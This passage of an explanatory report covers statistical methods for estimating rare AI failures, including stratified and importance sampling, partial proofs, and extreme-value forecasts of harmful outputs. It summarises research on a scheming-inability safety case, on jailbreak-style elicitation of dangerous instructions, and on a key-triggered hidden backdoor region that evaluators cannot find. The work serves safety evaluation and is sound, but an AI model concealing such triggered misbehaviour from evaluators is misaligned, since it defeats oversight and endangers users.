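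A good development record gives a somewhat better prior, and a clean test then improves on it, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the combined evidence still falls far short of what the most critical systems require. They reached the same conclusion when they revisited the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), adding that longer simulated tests leave doubt about whether the automatic checker can recognise a failure. They were disappointed that the industry still had little data on how often recommended practices work, or how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues said that how to justify strong enough priors for self-driving cars was an unsolved problem.

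Assigning likelihood ratios to evidence other than random samples is hard too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claims it supported were true than if they were false. They found this useful for examining the evidence but did not publish the ratios, because the numbers were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Multiplying the ratios of overlapping results would count the same evidence more than once.

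## Can the region be found with fewer samples?

The region can be found with fewer samples if the evaluator already has some information about where the failures are. In the running example, random sampling takes 5,990 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the region, whatever the region consists of. Other methods can need a hundredth as many, but they require information that random sampling doesn't, such as a description of the region, a proof about the inputs outside it, or a warning sign in the answers to nearby inputs.

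### Sampling inside a named region

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by the groups' shares of the test distribution. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the model does badly on questions in a certain dialect and can obtain such questions directly. Getting m inputs from the region then takes m draws instead of m/ε.

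| Purpose | Random draws | Draws inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 95% chance of seeing one failure from the region | 5,990 | 5 |
| Measuring q to within 10 percentage points | 96,000 | 96 |

The evaluator can't simply pool these results with the others. If 48 of 96 inputs from the region fail, and 10 of 1,000 inputs from outside it, the pooled failure rate is 58/1,096, or 5.3%. This is five times too high, because the sample contains far more of the region than the test distribution does. Weighting each group by its share gives the correct average:

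0.001 × 48/96 + 0.999 × 10/1,000 = 0.01049

Stratified sampling is useful here for measuring the region itself, but it makes the average no more precise than before. The average's standard error is still about 0.31 percentage points, almost all of it from the 1,000 inputs outside the region. The most precise estimate of the average comes from dividing the sample in proportion to each group's share times the standard deviation of a single result in that group. In the running example, that puts only five of every 1,000 inputs in the region and reduces the total sample needed by only about 4%.

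The evaluator needs ε to compute the weights, and can estimate it without running the model by labelling which logged inputs belong to the region. About 100 of every 100,000 will, which gives ε with a standard error of about 10% of its value. The inputs drawn from the region must also be typical of it. If someone writes especially difficult questions in the dialect, the test will overestimate q.

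An evaluator who suspects 20 groups of inputs can test five inputs from each, or 100 in total. If one of the groups is the region, the chance of seeing a failure from it is 97%. An evaluator with no suspicions could divide the whole test distribution into 1,000 equal groups, but testing five inputs from each would take 5,000 inputs. Random sampling needs about 6,900 for the same 97% chance, so most of the saving comes from having a short list of suspected groups.

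### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

*Importance sampling* doesn't need separate groups. The evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution Q, which favours inputs likely to cause failures, and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of input x under the test distribution, the estimate of the average failure rate from n inputs is

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

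where f(xᵢ) is 1 if the model fails on the i-th input and 0 if it passes. An input that Q draws ten times too often counts for a tenth as much.

In the running example, suppose half the inputs drawn from Q come from the region. Each failure in the region then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each failure elsewhere has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator expects 250 failures in the region and five outside it. The weighted sum is 250 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998 = 10.49, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01049 again.

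The best possible Q draws each input in proportion to P(x) times the model's failure rate on x, but nobody knows those failure rates beforehand. Kim and colleagues approximate this Q with the *cross-entropy method*, which adjusts Q based on the failures found so far. For each of their mathematics templates, Q assigns a separate probability to every value of each blank.

1. Start with all values of each blank equally likely, which is also the test distribution.
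2. Draw a batch of problems from Q and run the model on them.
3. Keep only the problems that the model got wrong. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and return to step 2.
4. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that had each value, weighting every failure by P/Q.
5. Set the new Q to 90% of the old probabilities plus 10% of these shares, and return to step 2.

After ten rounds, they mix Q with the test distribution, which makes up 10% to 50% of the mixture. This is called *defensive sampling*, and it limits the weights. Without it, some region might be sampled a hundred times less often under Q than under the test distribution, and a single failure there would count as a hundred.

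In Gemini's problems about a fruit field, nearly all the failures that remained after 16 attempts per vote required computing 35 × 43. If every round contains such failures and no others, ten updates raise the probability of the area 35 from 1/9 to 0.69 and of the number 43 from 1/60 to 0.66. Q then draws this combination about 45% of the time, up from 0.185% at the start.

This is also the case where Kim and colleagues report the largest reduction in sample size. Importance sampling needed 156 times fewer problems than random sampling to get an equally narrow confidence interval. The reduction was much smaller elsewhere. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that they report at the highest number of attempts per vote, with 10% defensive sampling, the median reduction was a factor of 4.6. Gemini's failures on the popcorn problems were spread over many values, and importance sampling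 gave no reduction there. Even on the fruit problems, the factor was only 1.06 with four attempts per vote, when most failures were scattered.

These factors describe how much faster the method measures a failure rate and don't apply to finding the first failure. Because step 3 leaves Q unchanged after a round without failures, the method keeps drawing from the test distribution until it finds a failure. If the running example had no background failures, ten rounds of 500 problems, the smallest batch size in the study, would miss the region 8% of the time, the same as 5,000 random inputs. If the region were ten times smaller, they would miss it 78% of the time.

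Background failures don't solve this problem, because they raise Q's probability for whatever values they happen to contain. Finding one region can also make another harder to find. Suppose all the failures in ten rounds come from one region, while a second, unseen region depends on two other values. Q's probability for each of those values falls by 10% per round, to 35% of its starting level, so Q draws the pair at 12% of its original rate. Drawing 10% of samples from the test distribution and the rest from Q raises this to 21%.

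The method also needs a complete list of possible inputs and their probabilities, which a template provides but ordinary prompts don't. And because Q treats each blank separately, it can't learn a rule that can't be detected from any single blank, such as the odd-or-even rule described earlier.

### Proving part of the input space safe

For some programs, a proof can replace most of the sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random tests with a solver, which is software that checks logical formulas. Its introductory example is a simple safety monitor that receives whole numbers, with small numbers much more common than large ones. For every number below 50, the monitor takes the same path through its code and reports "safe". The solver proves this with one query, which covers 99.43% of the inputs. Larger numbers go through a condition that the solver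 can't analyse, so the tool samples only from the larger numbers. Each of these tests is about 175 times as informative as a test on a random input, because only one random input in 175 is that large.

Let w be the share of inputs that the proof leaves open. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate within that share. By the rule of three, n clean tests there give an upper bound of 3/n on the rate within the share, and so 3w/n overall. To show that the overall rate is at most τ, the tester needs

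n = 3w/τ

instead of 3/τ. The table gives the number of tests for a limit of one failure in a billion inputs.

| Share of inputs left unproved | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| One in 1,000 | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |
| One in a billion or less | none |

The tester must be able to produce inputs in the unproved share directly. Ray and Thakkar can do this because they know the probability of every input and assume that the numbers within an input are independent. A tester who instead draws ordinary inputs and discards those already covered must draw 1/w inputs on average for each one kept. This brings the number of draws back to 3/τ, although the program only has to run on the inputs kept.

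Even many ordinary programs are unsuitable. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a software verification competition and could evaluate 126. Of the rest, 158 used features their tool doesn't support, such as pointers and decimal arithmetic, and 147 exceeded the time limit. The tool determined the exact failure rate of 59 of the 126. It did better than plain sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62, so its advantage depends heavily on the program. In a separate test, on a program that classifies the load on a system, the tool needed about 520 runs to determine whether a rate of 0.67% was above or below a given limit. Plain sampling could not determine this within 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

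A large language model has little structure that such a proof could use. Every prompt goes through the same billions of arithmetic operations, so no line of code sends 99% of prompts down a simple, safe path. The proof also requires an exact definition of failure, which is easy to write for "the warning sounds too late" but not for "the advice is harmful".

The method has better prospects for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an airline's website answers 99% of requests with conventional code and passes the remaining 1%, all about refunds, to a language model. If engineers prove the conventional code correct, the evaluator has to test only refund requests. If the running example's region lies entirely within that 1%, it makes up a tenth of the refund requests. With no background failures, the evaluator would then need 59 random refund requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure,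 instead of 5,990 random requests of all kinds. Engineers might also prove that the website never pays a refund above a certain amount, whatever the model writes. This would rule out excessive refunds for every input, but not rude or false answers.

The bound 3w/n, like any bound from a clean evaluation, holds only for the test's mix of inputs. Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows the distribution exactly and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

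### Extrapolating from near-failures

A prompt that produces an unwanted answer once in a million attempts looks perfectly safe in a normal test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

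score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

This scale spreads out very small probabilities. Elicitation probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁶, 0.01 and 0.5 have scores of about −3.1, −2.6, −1.5 and 0.4. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. The forecast extends that line:

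1. Calculate the score of each of n prompts and take the ten highest.
2. Estimate that a share i/(n + 1) of all prompts exceeds the i-th highest score.
3. Fit the straight line ln(share) = a · score + c to these ten points.
4. For N prompts in use, find the score that a share 1/N exceeds, which is −(ln N + c)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.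 The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes hundreds of answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and then reweighting the results. However, this only reduces the number of answers needed to measure prompts that the evaluator already has.

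The forecast can extrapolate from ordinary prompts to slightly worse ones, but not to a separate region that the sample missed. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 random prompts and none is in the running example's region, where every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.5. The highest elicitation probability in the sample is 10⁻⁸, the tenth highest is about 10⁻¹⁰, and the eight between them lie on the line joining them. The fitted slope is about −10, and the table shows the forecast.

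| Prompts in use | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Expected prompts from the region | Highest elicitation probability if the region exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0000004 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

For a million prompts, the forecast is too low by a factor of 5,000. A model without the region would have produced the same ten scores and the same line, so a better fitting method could not have helped. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of drawing no input from the region, and the chance would be 90% if the region had a mass of 0.0001. When the sample does include a prompt from the region, a few repeated answers to it reveal the failure without a forecast.

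Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later examined this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a game they built in which a small model must keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a simulated deployment of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast was usually too low, as they intended.

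They found the same error with prompts they had not constructed. They took real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in the WildChat collection's metadata and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

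The forecast can also be too high. A probability can't exceed 1 and an answer can't exceed the maximum length, so the highest scores may level off while the line continues upward. In separate simulations on WildChat conversations, which forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four scores and too low for one. For offensive words, it was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

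Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its highest scores do follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. But the training prompts included the rare attacks, and a developer can't train a model to be predictable in a region that is missing from both the training prompts and the test.

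### Choosing each input in light of earlier answers

An evaluator can use the model's earlier answers to choose later inputs, as a human tester does when they get a strange answer and try something similar next. Srivastava proves that for some regions, no such strategy helps.

He scatters the region over the input space so that its members have nothing in common. A function h gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the region consists of the inputs whose number is below ε. To construct h for a test of n queries, he treats inputs as numbers and uses a polynomial of degree n − 1 with random coefficients. Just as one point doesn't determine a straight line, n − 1 points don't determine this polynomial, so knowing h for n − 1 inputs gives no information about its value for any other input.

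Outside the region, the unsafe model answers exactly like a safe one. Until a query falls in the region, the evaluator therefore learns nothing about where it is, and any new input has the same chance ε of being in it. Srivastava adds up these chances to show that n queries find the region with probability at most nε, which is 10% for 100 queries and ε = 0.001. If the queries are all different, their numbers are independent, so the exact probability is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or 9.5%. Random sampling has the same formula, so even the best strategy needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of finding the region.

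The same reasoning as for random tests gives a lower bound on the average error in estimating the failure rate in use:

(εL/4)(1 − nε)

L is again the difference between the two models' failure rates inside the region. This bound uses ε instead of the ε′ in the bound for random tests, because a region scattered in this way makes up, on average, the same share of every distribution. With ε = 0.001, L = 0.5 and 100 queries, the error is at least 0.011 percentage points. The bound is small because the whole region adds only 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate.

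Srivastava's second construction requires a secret key to make a hidden region common in use. Every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if a particular function turns the second part into the first. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Whoever controls the deployment has the key and can make every input trigger the behaviour, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one that does. The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the behaviour.

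These are worst cases, and Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive search beats random sampling for other kinds of model. It clearly can when the evaluator can recognize inputs near the region. Suppose the running example's region lies inside a wider group that makes up 3% of inputs, and the model's answers throughout that group are noticeably hesitant. With 99 random inputs, the evaluator has a 95% chance of finding the wider group. If they can then generate more inputs from it, another 179 give a 95% chance of finding a failure from the region. The evaluator therefore needs 278 inputs for a 90% chance of success, compared with about 4,600 using random sampling alone.

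*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of partial signal to study excessively long answers. A prompt that produces a 2,000-word answer may be close to one that produces 20,000 words, even though 2,000 words isn't yet a failure. The paper's method, RareTrap, generates each prompt from 200 random numbers, so small changes to the numbers give related prompts.

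They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, those of at least 492 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then repeatedly made small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the answer stayed above that length. This produced a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of their answers had at least 1,022 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the last set, about 23% of the answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens. Each of the three earlier steps kept one prompt in ten, so the estimated probability of such a long answer is

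0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

RareTrap's whole search took 3,700 answers and ended with more than 200 examples of that length. The same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one on average, and none about 42% of the time. In the four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with random sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs was within the random estimate's margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy for events much rarer than those.

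The estimate applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens, not user questions. Sonnet's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with its safety filter. RareTrap uses a second, small language model to turn the random numbers into text, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Text is hard to change gradually, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead applies adaptive sampling to the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt.

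With only pass/fail grades, RareTrap could not pick a best tenth to start from if all 1,000 initial prompts passed, because they would be tied. A finer grade helps only if prompts near the region score worse than those farther away. For example, if a model computes 35 × 42 and 35 × 44 perfectly, those results give a tester no reason to try 35 × 43 next.
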